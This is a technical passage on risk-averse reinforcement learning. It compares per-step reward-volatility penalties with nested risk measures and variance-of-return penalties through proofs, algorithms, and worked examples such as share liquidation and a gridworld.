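Bisi and colleagues had already proved that $\mathrm{Var}(G) \le \nu^2/(1-\gamma)^2$ for tasks that never end. This bound equals $\Gamma\hat\nu^2$, so the bound with separate targets is at least as tight. Neither bound holds in reverse. For example, the van's coin-toss round has a volatility of 800 even though its return variance is zero.

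The bound on the variance of the return fails when the length of the episode is random. Suppose a van earns 1 on every leg, and the day ends after one leg or three with equal probability. Every reward equals its target, so both volatilities are zero, but the return is 1 or 3, with a variance of 1. An operator can restore the bound by counting each missing leg as a reward of 0, so that every day has three steps. The second and third legs then have a variance of 1/4 each, and the bound is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. The agent is now penalised for uncertainty about when the day will end, which the operator may or may not want.

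### What low volatility implies about a bad total

Suppose a task has 50 undiscounted steps, and the reward at each step has a variance of 0.04. Then $\varsigma^2 = 50 \times 0.04 = 2$ and $\Gamma = 50$, so the variance of the return is at most 100. If the rewards are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the return is 2.

Cantelli's inequality converts a variance into a limit on the chance of a shortfall. If the return has variance $\sigma^2$, the probability that it falls at least $k$ below its mean is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + k^2)$. To prove this, let $D = E[G] - G$ be the shortfall and take any $t \ge 0$. Whenever $D \ge k$, the square $(D+t)^2$ is at least $(k+t)^2$, so

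$$P(D \ge k) \le \frac{E[(D+t)^2]}{(k+t)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 + t^2}{(k+t)^2}.$$

Choosing $t = \sigma^2/k$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+k^2)$. For a shortfall of 20, the limits are:

| How the 50 steps are related | Variance of the return | Chance of a shortfall of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | at most 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.1 between every two steps | 11.8 | at most 2.9% |
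| Correlation of 0.5 between every two steps | 51 | at most 11.3% |
| All deviations equal | 100 | at most 20% |

The 20% in the last row can be reached, so a better proof could not lower it. Suppose each reward is 0.4 below its target with probability 0.2 and 0.1 above it with probability 0.8. Each reward then has a variance of 0.04, and the volatility over 50 steps is 2 whether or not the steps are independent. If a single event, such as a market crash, decides all 50 steps at once, the return falls exactly 20 below its mean with probability 0.2. If the steps are independent, a shortfall of 20 requires all 50 rewards to fall below target, which has a probability of about $10^{-35}$.

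A per-step penalty therefore protects only weakly against a cause that affects many steps at once. An operator who knows nothing about how the steps are related, and who accepts at most a 1% chance of falling 20 or more below plan, must keep the variance of the return to about 4 or less. The bound guarantees this only if the standard deviation of each step is at most about 0.04, instead of 0.2.

The penalty also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If a step's reward has variance $v$ and is split into two equal halves that always move together, each half has variance $v/4$, so the total penalty drops by half even though the agent behaves as before. If the halves are independent, the total penalty stays the same. A penalty weight that works for daily steps may therefore be too low for hourly ones.

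### Finding a policy when the target depends on it

If all steps share one target, an action late in the episode changes the average reward and therefore the penalty on earlier steps. Xia (2020) explains in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* that this is why Bellman's equation fails for the problem. If each step has its own target, an action in one branch changes the penalty on the same step in all the other branches.

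The solution is to treat the target as a free number. The mean is the constant with the smallest expected squared distance from an uncertain amount, so $\mathrm{Var}(X) = \min_y E[(X-y)^2]$. The agent can therefore maximise the average of $r - \lambda(r-y)^2$ over both the policy and $y$, and arrive at the same optimum. For any fixed $y$, this is an ordinary decision problem with a modified reward. Zhang and colleagues use this in an algorithm they call mean-variance policy iteration:

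1. Evaluate the current policy and set $y$ to its average step reward.
2. Replace every reward $r$ with $r - \lambda(r-y)^2$, and find the best policy for the new rewards with any standard method.
3. Go back to step 1 with that policy, and stop when the policy no longer changes.

The objective can never fall from one round to the next. Let $F(\pi, y)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when the target is $y$, and $F(\pi)$ its value when the target is its own mean. Then

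$$F(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ \ge\ F(\pi_{\text{new}}, y) \ \ge\ F(\pi_{\text{old}}, y) \ =\ F(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

This holds, from left to right, because a policy's penalty is smallest when the target is its own mean reward, the new policy is the best one for $y$, and $y$ was the old policy's mean reward. The same argument works with a separate target for each step if $y$ is a list of those targets and the agent knows which step it is on.

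The same reasoning shows that the agent never needs to randomise. Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that once the target is set to its optimal value, what remains is an ordinary Markov decision problem, which has a deterministic optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. Penalising the variance of the whole return takes more computation. The corresponding algorithm by Xia and Yu must add a running record of past rewards to the state, because whether a reward late in the episode improves the objective depends on the earlier rewards.

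The loop can still stop at the wrong policy. Consider a single step that depends on a fair coin, with a penalty weight of 3. On heads the reward is 4, and on tails the agent chooses between 4 and 5. If it plans to choose 4, the reward is always 4, so the plan has a value of 4. Planning to choose 5 gives a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a value of $4.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = 3.75$, so the best plan is to choose 4.

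If the loop starts from the plan to take 5, it sets the target to 4.5. After tails, 5 scores $5 - 3 \times 0.25 = 4.25$ and 4 scores 3.25, so the loop keeps the inferior plan and stops. Xia derived a formula that explains this. When an agent changes its policy, the true change in the objective equals the change calculated with the old target, plus the penalty weight times the squared change in the mean. Calculated with the old target, switching from 5 to 4 lowers the objective by 0.5. But the mean also falls by 0.5, which adds $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, so the true change is a gain of 0.25. Because the added term is never negative, any improvement the loop finds is real, but the loop can miss other improvements.

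Xia and Ma's algorithm finds the true optimum for one common target when the objective is the long-run average. It relies on the best policy changing at only finitely many values of the target. In the coin example, the only such value is 4⅓. The agent takes 4 when the target is below 4⅓ and 5 when it is above. Solving each ordinary problem rules out a set of policies, and the algorithm repeats this until none are left to check.

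With separate targets, the search has to cover one number for every step. For small problems, Cacciamani and colleagues search over complete lists of targets and solve an ordinary problem for each list, starting from the solution for the previous one. They also show why separate targets rule out a shortcut available with a common target. In tasks of fixed length, a planner with a common target could use the reward $r - \beta' r^2$ and try different values of $\beta'$, because two policies with the same expected return differ in volatility only through their squared rewards. With separate targets, volatility also depends on how the expected return is spread over the steps.

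### Learning by gradient

Large tasks have too many states to solve exactly. An agent can instead improve a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, by making many small changes. Bisi and colleagues define $X(s,a)$ as the expected discounted sum of squared deviations that follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies a linear equation of the same form as Bellman's,

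$$X(s,a) = (r(s,a) - J)^2 + \gamma\, E[X(s',a')],$$

and the gradient of reward volatility is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \nu^2 = E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; X(s,a)\big],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the policy visits, with later visits discounted. Moving against this gradient makes actions less likely if more volatility than usual follows them. The formula treats $J$ as a constant even though any change to the policy also moves $J$. This is legitimate because the mean minimises the squared distance, so a small shift of the target away from it has no first-order effect.

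In each update, the agent runs a batch of episodes and takes the average reward as the target. It reduces each reward by $\lambda$ times its squared deviation from the target and credits each action with the modified rewards that came after it. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the actions with more credit more likely. Bisi and colleagues' main algorithm, Trust Region Volatility Optimization (TRVO), also limits how far the policy can move in one update. The exact form of this limit guarantees that the objective doesn't fall, but practical versions use approximations that lose the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues regard TRVO as a special case of their loop, derived differently.

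Cacciamani and colleagues extend the gradient formula to a separate target for each step. The agent estimates each target by averaging that step's rewards over the episodes still running. This takes more data, because a step has only one reward per episode. If the agent uses the same ten episodes to set a target and to measure deviations from it, it underestimates that step's variance by a tenth on average. Bisi and colleagues show that removing such a bias completely requires three separate sets of episodes, although the bias from a single set shrinks as the set grows.

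### One-sided and utility-based penalties

Squared deviations penalise rewards above the target as much as rewards equally far below it, so Cacciamani and colleagues also allow any other loss function $\ell$ that is zero at zero and never negative. They set each step's target to the number that minimises the expected loss $\ell(r_i - \text{target})$. This is the mean again for $\ell(x) = \beta x^2$ and the median for $\ell(x) = \beta|x|$.

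The obvious one-sided choice, a penalty on shortfalls alone, doesn't work when the target is free to move. A target below every possible reward would make the penalty vanish, however risky the policy. Rewards above the target must cost something too. The variant they call monotone mean-volatility uses

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \beta x^2 & \text{if } x \le 1/(2\beta) \\ x - 1/(4\beta) & \text{if } x > 1/(2\beta). \end{cases}$$

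Beyond the threshold, each extra unit of reward adds one unit to the penalty, so a larger windfall leaves the agent's score unchanged instead of lowering it. In the coin example, the plan to take 5 is now worth about 4.08 instead of 3.75, so the agent chooses it over the certain 4.

Another family sets $\ell(x) = x - u(x)$, where $u$ is an increasing, concave utility function with $u(0) = 0$ and a slope of 1 at zero. With exponential utility, each step contributes the entropic measure of its own reward, with $\theta = \beta$. If $u(x)$ is $x/\alpha$ for losses and 0 for gains, each step contributes its CVaR at level $\alpha$. Xia and Ma note that CVaR, like variance, is the optimum over a free number. Each of these CVaRs uses the probabilities as they stood at the start, so adding them up does not give nested CVaR.

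### Fixed and recomputed targets

In the coin example with the squared penalty, the agent plans to take 4. Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent recomputes its target using only what can still happen. Taking 5 now has no variance and scores 5, so the agent takes 5 instead. The same reversal occurs for any penalty weight above 2, so penalising the variance of step rewards does not give time consistency.

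Keeping the original target of 4 prevents the reversal. Taking 5 then scores $5 - 3 \times 1^2 = 2$, so the agent takes 4 as planned. Fixed targets work in general because they leave the agent with an ordinary decision problem, in which a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. However, the agent refuses a sure gain of 1.

Changing the loss function removes only some reversals. With monotone mean-volatility, the planner takes 5 both before and after this toss. With the exponential version, it can still reverse its choice, although the entropic measure is time-consistent when applied to an undiscounted return. Suppose heads gives rewards of −10 and then 10, while tails offers a choice between 0 then 1 and 2 then 0, with $\beta = 1$. Before the toss, the possible −10 dominates the first step's value, so the reward after tails at that step hardly matters. The planner values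 0 then 1 at about −7.6 and 2 then 0 at about −8.6, so it prefers 0 then 1. After tails, the values are 1 and 2, and it switches to 2 then 0.

*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) distinguishes several ways a planner can respond to such conflicts. A pre-committer makes its plan at the start and keeps to it. A sophisticated planner predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan it will actually follow. A third kind optimises again at every step. The coin example shows all three if we add a sure reward of 3.9 that the agent can take instead of tossing the coin.

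| Planner | Opening choice | After tails | Possible rewards | Value judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-committer | Toss | Takes 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Optimises again at every step | Toss | Takes 5 | 4 or 5 | 3.75 |
| Sophisticated | Sure reward | – | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The sophisticated planner predicts that it would take 5 after tails, so it values the toss at only 3.75 and avoids it, even though the toss never yields less than 4. Its foresight leads to the lowest reward of the three because a variance penalty violates monotonicity.

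The loss from giving up commitment can grow with the length of the task. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, compare the pre-committed and sophisticated plans of an investor who penalises the variance of final wealth. Judged by the investor's own objective at the start, both plans beat holding only bonds in their example with one risky asset. By their formulas, the advantage after $N$ periods is $1.04^N - 1$ for the committed plan and $0.04N$ for the sophisticated plan. Over ten periods, the committed plan's advantage is 0.48 and the sophisticated plan's is 0.40. Over fifty, they are 6.1 and 2.0.

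They also show that the committed plan becomes time-consistent if the state contains the whole probability distribution of wealth instead of the investor's actual wealth. In the coin example, such a planner would choose one rule for both sides of the coin and never evaluate tails alone. Xia and Yu object that the enlarged problem is computationally intractable. A per-step penalty is easier to handle because the agent needs to remember only one target per step.

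Lesmana and Pun argue against commitment because a long plan can become outdated when events differ from what the planner expected. They want an agent that acts for a person to keep its plan open to revision. Cacciamani and colleagues reply that the start is "righteously special" because that is when planning and budgeting take place. They focus on risk as seen from that moment, and regard risk as seen from later states, which dynamic risk measures address, as a complementary question.

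Their reply is convincing when other people rely on the original figures, as when a treasury department has arranged financing around them. But it does not justify refusing the extra 1, because a bank could accept the money and still report 4 against its budget. Cacciamani and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the agent may hold back part of a reward and count it at a later step, but they could not solve the enlarged problem exactly. The reply also does not cover a planner that discovers its model was wrong, because the planner's targets then rest on probabilities that nobody believes any more.

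Many trained agents behave as pre-committers because of how they were trained. Mean-variance policy iteration and the gradient methods both set their targets from the start of the episode. If the operator then runs the finished policy without further planning or training, the targets stay fixed during each episode. Reversals become possible when the agent also plans while it acts, or when its designers restart training from the middle of an episode.

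## Theory: where the two criteria predict different behaviour

Nested risk measures and per-step penalties can favour different plans even for an agent that knows every probability and never revises its plan. Four small problems show where this happens and where neither criterion accounts for something an operator may care about. Rewards are undiscounted unless a discount factor appears, and penalties are squared deviations from the target.

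### Swings that cancel

Cacciamani and colleagues built a two-step problem to distinguish the two criteria. The agent picks a number $a$, then receives a first reward $s$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $a$ and variance $a^2$. The second reward is $1 - s$, so the return is always 1, and any measure of the return alone gives every choice of $a$ the same score.

So does every nested measure, because the first reward reveals the second, as in the van's coin-toss round:

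$$\rho_0\big(s + \rho_1(1-s)\big) = \rho_0(s + 1 - s) = \rho_0(1) = 1.$$

A penalty with a common target does depend on $a$. The target is 1/2, and the two rewards are always equally far from it, so

$$\hat\nu^2 = 2E\big[(s-\tfrac12)^2\big] = 2a^2 + 2(a-\tfrac12)^2.$$

The term $2a^2$ comes from uncertainty and the other term comes from unevenness. Their sum is smallest at $a = 1/4$. With separate targets, only the uncertainty term remains, so $\varsigma^2 = 2a^2$ and the best choice is $a = 0$.

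| Choice of $a$ | Expected rewards | Common target, $\hat\nu^2$ | Separate targets, $\varsigma^2$ | Any nested measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, then 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.25, then 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent with a common target accepts uncertain rewards to make them more even. At $a = 0$ the operator knows both rewards in advance. At $a = 1/4$ each reward has a standard deviation of 1/4, and the first step makes a loss about 16% of the time.

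The nested scores tie exactly only without discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each unit of reward moved from the second step to the first adds 0.1 to the return, and the nested value becomes $0.9 + 0.1\,\rho_0(s)$. The CVaR of $s$ at level 1/2 is about $0.2a$ for positive $a$, so a planner using that level chooses the largest possible $a$, regardless of how much the two rewards swing. At level 0.1 the CVaR is about $-0.76a$, and the planner chooses $a = 0$. An agent with separate targets and a penalty weight of 1 chooses an $a$ of about 0.03. Large swings lose money for an operator that has to borrow after a bad first step, but not for one with enough cash to bridge the two steps.

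### Equal variance, different tails

Now compare two rewards for a single step. The crash reward is −3 with probability 0.1 and +1/3 otherwise. The windfall reward is its mirror image, +3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 otherwise. Both have a mean of zero and the same variance:

$$0.1 \times 3^2 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac13\right)^2 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.$$

An agent with a squared penalty is therefore indifferent between the crash reward and the windfall reward at every penalty weight. The gain of 3 accounts for 90% of the windfall reward's penalty. If the crash reward were 0.01 higher in every case, its variance would stay the same and the agent would choose it.

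CVaR at level 0.1, the average over the worst tenth of cases, is −3 for the crash reward and −1/3 for the windfall reward. This difference depends on the level.

| CVaR level | Crash reward | Windfall reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3 | −0.33 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | −0.33 |

At level 1/2, any reward with a mean of zero ties with its mirror image, because the averages of its worst and best halves are equal in size and opposite in sign. At level 0.8 the ranking reverses, because the worst 80% of cases include many small gains for the crash reward but only small losses for the windfall reward. An operator might choose such a mild level to stop caution from compounding over many steps, but the agent would then prefer rare large losses to frequent small ones.

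The squared penalty does not distinguish the two rewards because it treats deviations above and below the target alike. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine measures of spread, including three that can count only the bad side. One of these is semi-variance, which averages the squared shortfalls below the mean and counts everything else as zero. It is 0.9 for the crash reward and 0.1 for the windfall reward. Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent draws, is 0.3 for both. A per-step penalty can also be one-sided. With the exponential loss of Cacciamani and colleagues and $\beta = 1$, the crash reward scores −0.98 and the windfall reward −0.23.

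Some operators want to penalise deviations in both directions, as variance does. A machined part, for example, can be too thick or too thin. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that manufacturers still prefer to trade off mean against variance because variance corresponds directly to the engineering notion of process variability.

Over several steps, nested CVaR can also give a large weight to very unlikely losses. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with a level of 0.1. The agent can accept a sure loss of 4, or take a path that gives 2 with probability 0.9. The path can also lead to a loss of 5, but only after four transitions in a row that each have a 10% chance, so the probability of this loss at the start is 1 in 10,000. CVaR at 0.1 counts each of these transitions as certain, so the nested value of the path is −5 and the agent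 takes the sure loss. A squared penalty with a weight of 1 would lower the path's score only from about 1.8 to about 1.4, so an agent with that penalty would take the path.

### Failures that repeat

Suppose an episode has two steps, each with a reward of +1 or −1 with equal odds. In one version, the rewards are independent. In the other, the second reward always equals the first, as when one fault spoils both steps. The chance that both rewards are −1 is 1/4 in the first version and 1/2 in the second.

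Each step has a variance of 1 in both versions, so the per-step penalty is 2 either way. But the variance of the return is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 + r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2),$$

where the covariance is 0 for independent steps and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the return therefore doubles from 2 to 4. A per-step penalty leaves out the covariance. Bisi and colleagues acknowledge this loss, which is the price of the linear equation behind their method.

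Nested CVaR at level 1/2 also gives both versions the same value, but for a different reason. With independent steps, the worst half of the second step's cases is −1 whatever happened first, so working backwards gives $-1 - 1 = -2$. With identical steps, the first reward determines the second, so the episode is worth −2 after a failure and 2 after a success, and the worst half of these cases is again −2. The nested value for independent steps is already calculated as if a failure follows a failure, so making this certain does not change it.

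This holds for any coherent one-step measure $\rho$ that the planner uses at both steps. If $X$ is the reward of one step, two independent steps have value $\rho(X) + \rho(X)$. Two steps whose rewards are always equal have value $\rho(2X)$, which is also $2\rho(X)$ because doubling a reward doubles its value under a coherent measure.

Between these extremes, let the second reward repeat the first with probability $p$. Each step on its own remains a fair coin toss.

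| $p$ | Both steps fail | Sum of step variances | Variance of the return | Static CVaR at 1/2 | Nested CVaR at 1/2 | Entropic, $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −0.87 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 2 | 3 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −1.33 |

Nested CVaR at 1/2 improves when good steps tend to follow bad ones, but does not get worse when failures tend to repeat. At a milder level of 0.8, it is −0.5 for independent steps, falls to about −0.66 at $p = 0.75$, and returns to −0.5 for identical steps, a pattern that is hard to defend.

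The entropic measure is the exception among time-consistent methods. It is not coherent, because doubling the stakes of an uncertain reward more than doubles its risk. A planner using it with $\theta = 1$ would give up as much as 0.46 in reward to replace identical steps with independent ones, and a planner using static CVaR at 1/2 would give up as much as 1. A planner using nested CVaR at 1/2 or a squared per-step penalty would give up nothing.

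Unlike the entropic measure, nested CVaR can assign different values to policies whose total rewards have the same distribution. In an example from *RA-PbRL* (2024), a paper on learning from human preferences, two policies have identical reward distributions and the same static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36.

### Steady rewards from unsteady actions

Suppose a van's round has ten legs, with two roads to choose from on each. Both roads on a leg give a reward of 5 and lead to the same next stop. A van that picks its roads by coin toss has a return of 50 and no variance at any step, so its round is worth 50 under every nested measure, the same as a fixed route. But it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the same route on two given days.

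The nested risk measures in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) cover randomness in the agent's own choices as well as in the environment. That makes no difference here, because the roads all give equal rewards and reweighting them cannot change the average.

When one road's reward is $d$ higher than the other's, a risk-neutral agent that chooses at random loses $d/2$ on average compared with always taking the better road. With a separate target for the step, the squared penalty raises the loss in the agent's score to $d/2 + \beta d^2/4$. Nested CVaR at level 1/2 values the random choice at the worse road's reward, so the loss is $d$. For $d = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, these losses are 0.05, 0.0525 and 0.1. Nested CVaR therefore discourages random choices between nearly equal roads twice as strongly as risk-neutral planning, while the squared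 penalty adds almost nothing. All three losses are zero when the rewards are equal.

An agent's actions can also keep changing as it learns, for a related reason. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), even a nearly optimal agent in the video game Pong may keep changing its preferred action where several actions have almost the same value. Across games, most changes were between actions that were not exactly equivalent, but a training method that widened the gaps between action values reduced these changes.

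Engineers can penalise a robot's actions directly to make it move more smoothly. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes this approach, on the grounds that smoothness depends only on the actions and is hard to convey through the reward. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures smoothness by the amount of rapid oscillation in a sequence of actions. A robot can move smoothly without behaving repeatably, for example by gliding left around an obstacle one day and right the next.

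Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the repeatability of agents built on language models by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $\hat p$ of the runs, its outcome consistency on that task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They measure consistency of actions by comparing how often each type of action occurs in each run and by counting the edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's.

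For example, suppose an agent always completes a task, but checks the customer's identity and then the booking in one run, and checks them in the opposite order in the next. Its outcomes and action frequencies are the same in both runs, so both consistency scores are 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, one for each action, so its score for consistency of order is 0. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on customer-service and general-assistant tasks and found a milder form of this pattern. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but in varying order. Their outcomes also varied, so their reward was not perfectly steady.

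### Which differences change the score, and what to test

Each row of this table describes a change to a policy that leaves the undiscounted mean return the same. The entries show whether the change affects the score.

| Change | Common-target penalty | Separate-target penalty | Nested CVaR | Variance of the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even rewards become uneven but stay predictable | Yes | No | No | No |
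| Certain, even rewards become uncertain but cancel out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A rare large gain becomes a rare large loss of the same size | No | No | Yes, except at level 1/2 | No |
| Independent steps become identical | No | No | No | Yes |
| Information about the total arrives gradually instead of all at once | No | No | Yes | No |
| A fixed choice among equally rewarded actions becomes random | No | No | No | No |

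Four predictions follow for agents that find the best plan under their criterion. Poor training could make an agent violate any of them, so a fair test compares agents that use the same algorithm and differ only in the criterion.

1. **Fluctuation.** In an undiscounted task where later rewards cancel earlier swings, a per-step penalty makes step rewards vary less around their targets. A nested measure gives the agent no reason to reduce these swings. If step rewards become steadier under a nested measure in such a task, something other than the criterion is responsible.

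2. **Tails.** When two actions have rewards with the same mean and variance, an agent with nested CVaR at a level well below 1/2 avoids the one with rare large losses, while an agent with a squared penalty has no preference. The prediction concerns single steps. It does not extend to the worst episodes, because nesting can overstate or understate the risk of the whole return, as Iancu and colleagues showed.

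3. **Persistence.** Offer the agent a small fee to make two identical ±1 steps independent. An agent with a squared penalty or nested CVaR refuses, while one with an entropic measure accepts if the fee is low enough.

4. **Actions.** When several actions have the same rewards and consequences, neither criterion makes the agent's sequence of actions more repeatable than risk-neutral training does. If the rewards differ slightly, nested CVaR at level 1/2 should reduce random choices more than a squared penalty with a moderate weight.

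## Small planning problems with known solutions

When a planner is given the probabilities and rewards of a small problem and solves it exactly, any odd behaviour comes from the objective, not from poor training.

### Selling a million shares in five days

Cacciamani and colleagues compared common and separate targets on a trader who has five days to sell a million shares at a starting price of 50 dollars. Selling fast pushes the price down, but selling slowly leaves the trader holding shares whose price may fall. The model and its parameters come from Almgren and Chriss (2000). Each share sells for 6.25 cents below the market price, plus a further 2.50 dollars below it for every million shares in that sale. Selling also permanently lowers the market price by 25 cents per million shares. The price moves randomly as well, with a standard deviation of 95 cents a day. The step reward is the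 day's change in the value of the trader's cash and remaining shares.

The table shows three selling schedules calculated from these parameters. Volatilities are in trillions of squared dollars, and the other amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Shares sold each day | Expected cost | Separate targets, $\varsigma^2$ | Common target, $\hat\nu^2$ | Nested CVaR at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 on all five days | 0.66 | 1.08 | 1.08 | −2.18 |
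| 600,000, then 300,000, then 100,000 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 0.88 | −1.66 |
| All on the first day | 2.56 | 0 | 5.25 | −2.56 |

An immediate sale carries no uncertainty, so its volatility around separate targets is zero. With a common target, which would be a loss of about 0.51 million a day, the first day's loss is about two million worse than the target and each of the four idle days is half a million better. Selling everything at once costs more than selling evenly and is more volatile around the common target, so no penalty weight on that volatility can make it the best plan.

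Cacciamani and colleagues' agents behaved this way. They never sold everything at once when they had a common target, however high the penalty weight. But with separate targets, they went from equal daily sales at low weights to a single sale at very high ones, as in Almgren and Chriss's solution.

That agreement is a weaker test than it looks. Almgren and Chriss penalise the variance of the total cost. Daily price changes in their model are independent, so if the trader fixes the schedule in advance, the variances of the steps add up to the variance of the total and the two objectives are the same. The result supports separate targets over a common one, but it can't show whether separate targets are better than a penalty on the total.

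Nested CVaR at level 1/2 favours the second of the three schedules. Selling everything on the first day would be optimal only at a level below about one in a million. At higher levels, holding back the last few shares saves more in selling costs than it adds in risk.

### Waiting beside the goal

The second problem is a small grid on which the agent moves one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 35, entering a hazard gives −35, and either one ends the episode. Every other step gives −1, and an episode lasts at most 35 steps. On 8% of moves, a random action replaces the one the agent chose. Cacciamani and colleagues solved this problem with separate targets, without any training.

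At low penalty weights, the agent takes the shortest route, through a narrow gap between hazards. Without noise, it enters the goal on the fourth step, for a return of 32. At moderate weights, it takes the same risky route but makes two pointless moves next to the goal before entering it on the sixth step, for a return of 30.

To see why, consider a simplified version in which, after three steps, the agent is next to the goal in three quarters of episodes and one step further away in the rest, with no more noise.

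| Plan | Reward at step 4 | Reward at step 5 | Mean return | $\varsigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter as soon as possible | 35 with probability 3/4, otherwise −1 | 35 if still running | 31.75 | 243 |
| Always enter at step 5 | −1 | 35 | 31 | 0 |

Waiting lowers the reward by 0.75 on average and removes all the volatility, so the agent waits whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.003. Once the target for step 4 is −1, a reward of 35 at that step is 36 above target and adds $1{,}296\beta$ to the penalty, while waiting one step lowers the reward by only 1.

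The return hardly varies under either plan. Entering as soon as possible gives 32 or 31, with a variance of 0.19, so a planner that penalizes the variance of the return would wait only if the penalty's weight were above 4. A planner that uses a nested risk measure would never wait, because receiving a certain 35 now is better than losing 1 and then receiving 35.

At high penalty weights, the agent heads straight for a hazard. The route to the goal passes close to hazards, so an episode on that route may end with a return of 35 or −35, and the penalty for this spread is large. The agent could instead stay near the edge of the grid for all 35 steps, for a return of −35, but noise can still push it into a hazard late in the episode and lower the return further. Entering a hazard immediately also gives a return of about −35, but it ends the episode, so no later step can add to the penalty.

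Cacciamani and colleagues find this reasonable, and perhaps more coherent than the long detours to the goal that other risk-averse methods produce. But it depends on the numbers. With a limit of 20 steps, an agent that stayed away from everything would lose only 20. If the hazard stands for a crash that the operator wants to avoid above almost all else, −35 is the wrong reward, and penalising the variance of the reward does not correct that.

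### What the other loss functions repaired

With monotone mean-volatility, which penalises large windfalls less, the agent kept to the sensible route at low weights and took a longer, safer route to the goal at some fairly high weights. But at moderately low weights it still took two unnecessary steps, and at moderately high weights it made a pointless round trip before finishing.

In the simplified version, this loss function doesn't change the weight at which the agent starts waiting. If the agent enters as soon as possible, the target for step 4 is 26, and a reward of 35 is not far enough above that to qualify for the milder penalty. At higher weights the reward does qualify, but it then counts for less than 35, while waiting still loses the agent only 1.

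The exponential version removed the round trips and produced the widest range of routes, but one route still had the unnecessary steps. In the simplified version, waiting begins at a weight of about 0.006 instead of 0.003. All three loss functions have this problem because each evaluates step 4 separately, so a reward of −1 there counts as a bad result even when 35 is certain to follow.

Cacciamani and colleagues expect large rewards with such unpredictable timing to be uncommon in finance. A per-step penalty needs more care in robotics and other tasks with a single reward for finishing, where such rewards are common.

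### Refusing reward after good luck

Penalising the variance of the return avoids most of this waiting but creates another problem. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, studied episodes in which rewards are never negative and the agent maximises the expected total reward minus $\lambda$ times its variance. They proved that once the agent's accumulated reward exceeds a computable threshold, every optimal policy minimises the expected reward from then on.

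To see why, let $\mu$ be the mean total. Suppose the agent has been lucky and has reached a total of $w$, on a path with a small probability $p$. Collecting a small extra amount $\delta$ raises the mean by $p\delta$ and the variance by about $2p\delta(w-\mu)$, so the score changes by about

$$p\delta\,\big[1 - 2\lambda(w-\mu)\big].$$

This is negative once $w$ is above $\mu + 1/(2\lambda)$. With a mean of 10 and $\lambda = 0.1$, extra reward lowers the score when the total is already above 15.

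In an example by Piribauer and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions. The first gives no reward. The second gives 3 at every step, and the episode ends with probability 0.9 after each step, so the total reward has a mean of 10/3 and a variance of 10/9. If $\lambda$ is above 3, the agent prefers the first action, even though the second always gives at least 3.

A squared per-step penalty doesn't depend on how lucky the agent has been so far, but it has a similar flaw within a single step. For a given target $y$, increasing the reward lowers the score once the reward is more than $1/(2\beta)$ above $y$. Nested measures avoid both problems because they are monotone.

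In *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) asked which other penalties on the total reward avoid the problem. They wanted the agent to go back to maximising expected reward once it has collected enough.

| Penalty on the total | Some optimal policy maximises reward after good luck | Optimal policies may have to randomise |
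|---|---|---|
| Variance | No | No |
| Semi-variance | Not in general, at any $\lambda$ | Yes |
| Mean absolute deviation | Guaranteed if $\lambda \le 1/2$ | Yes |
| Shortfall below a fixed threshold | Guaranteed | No |

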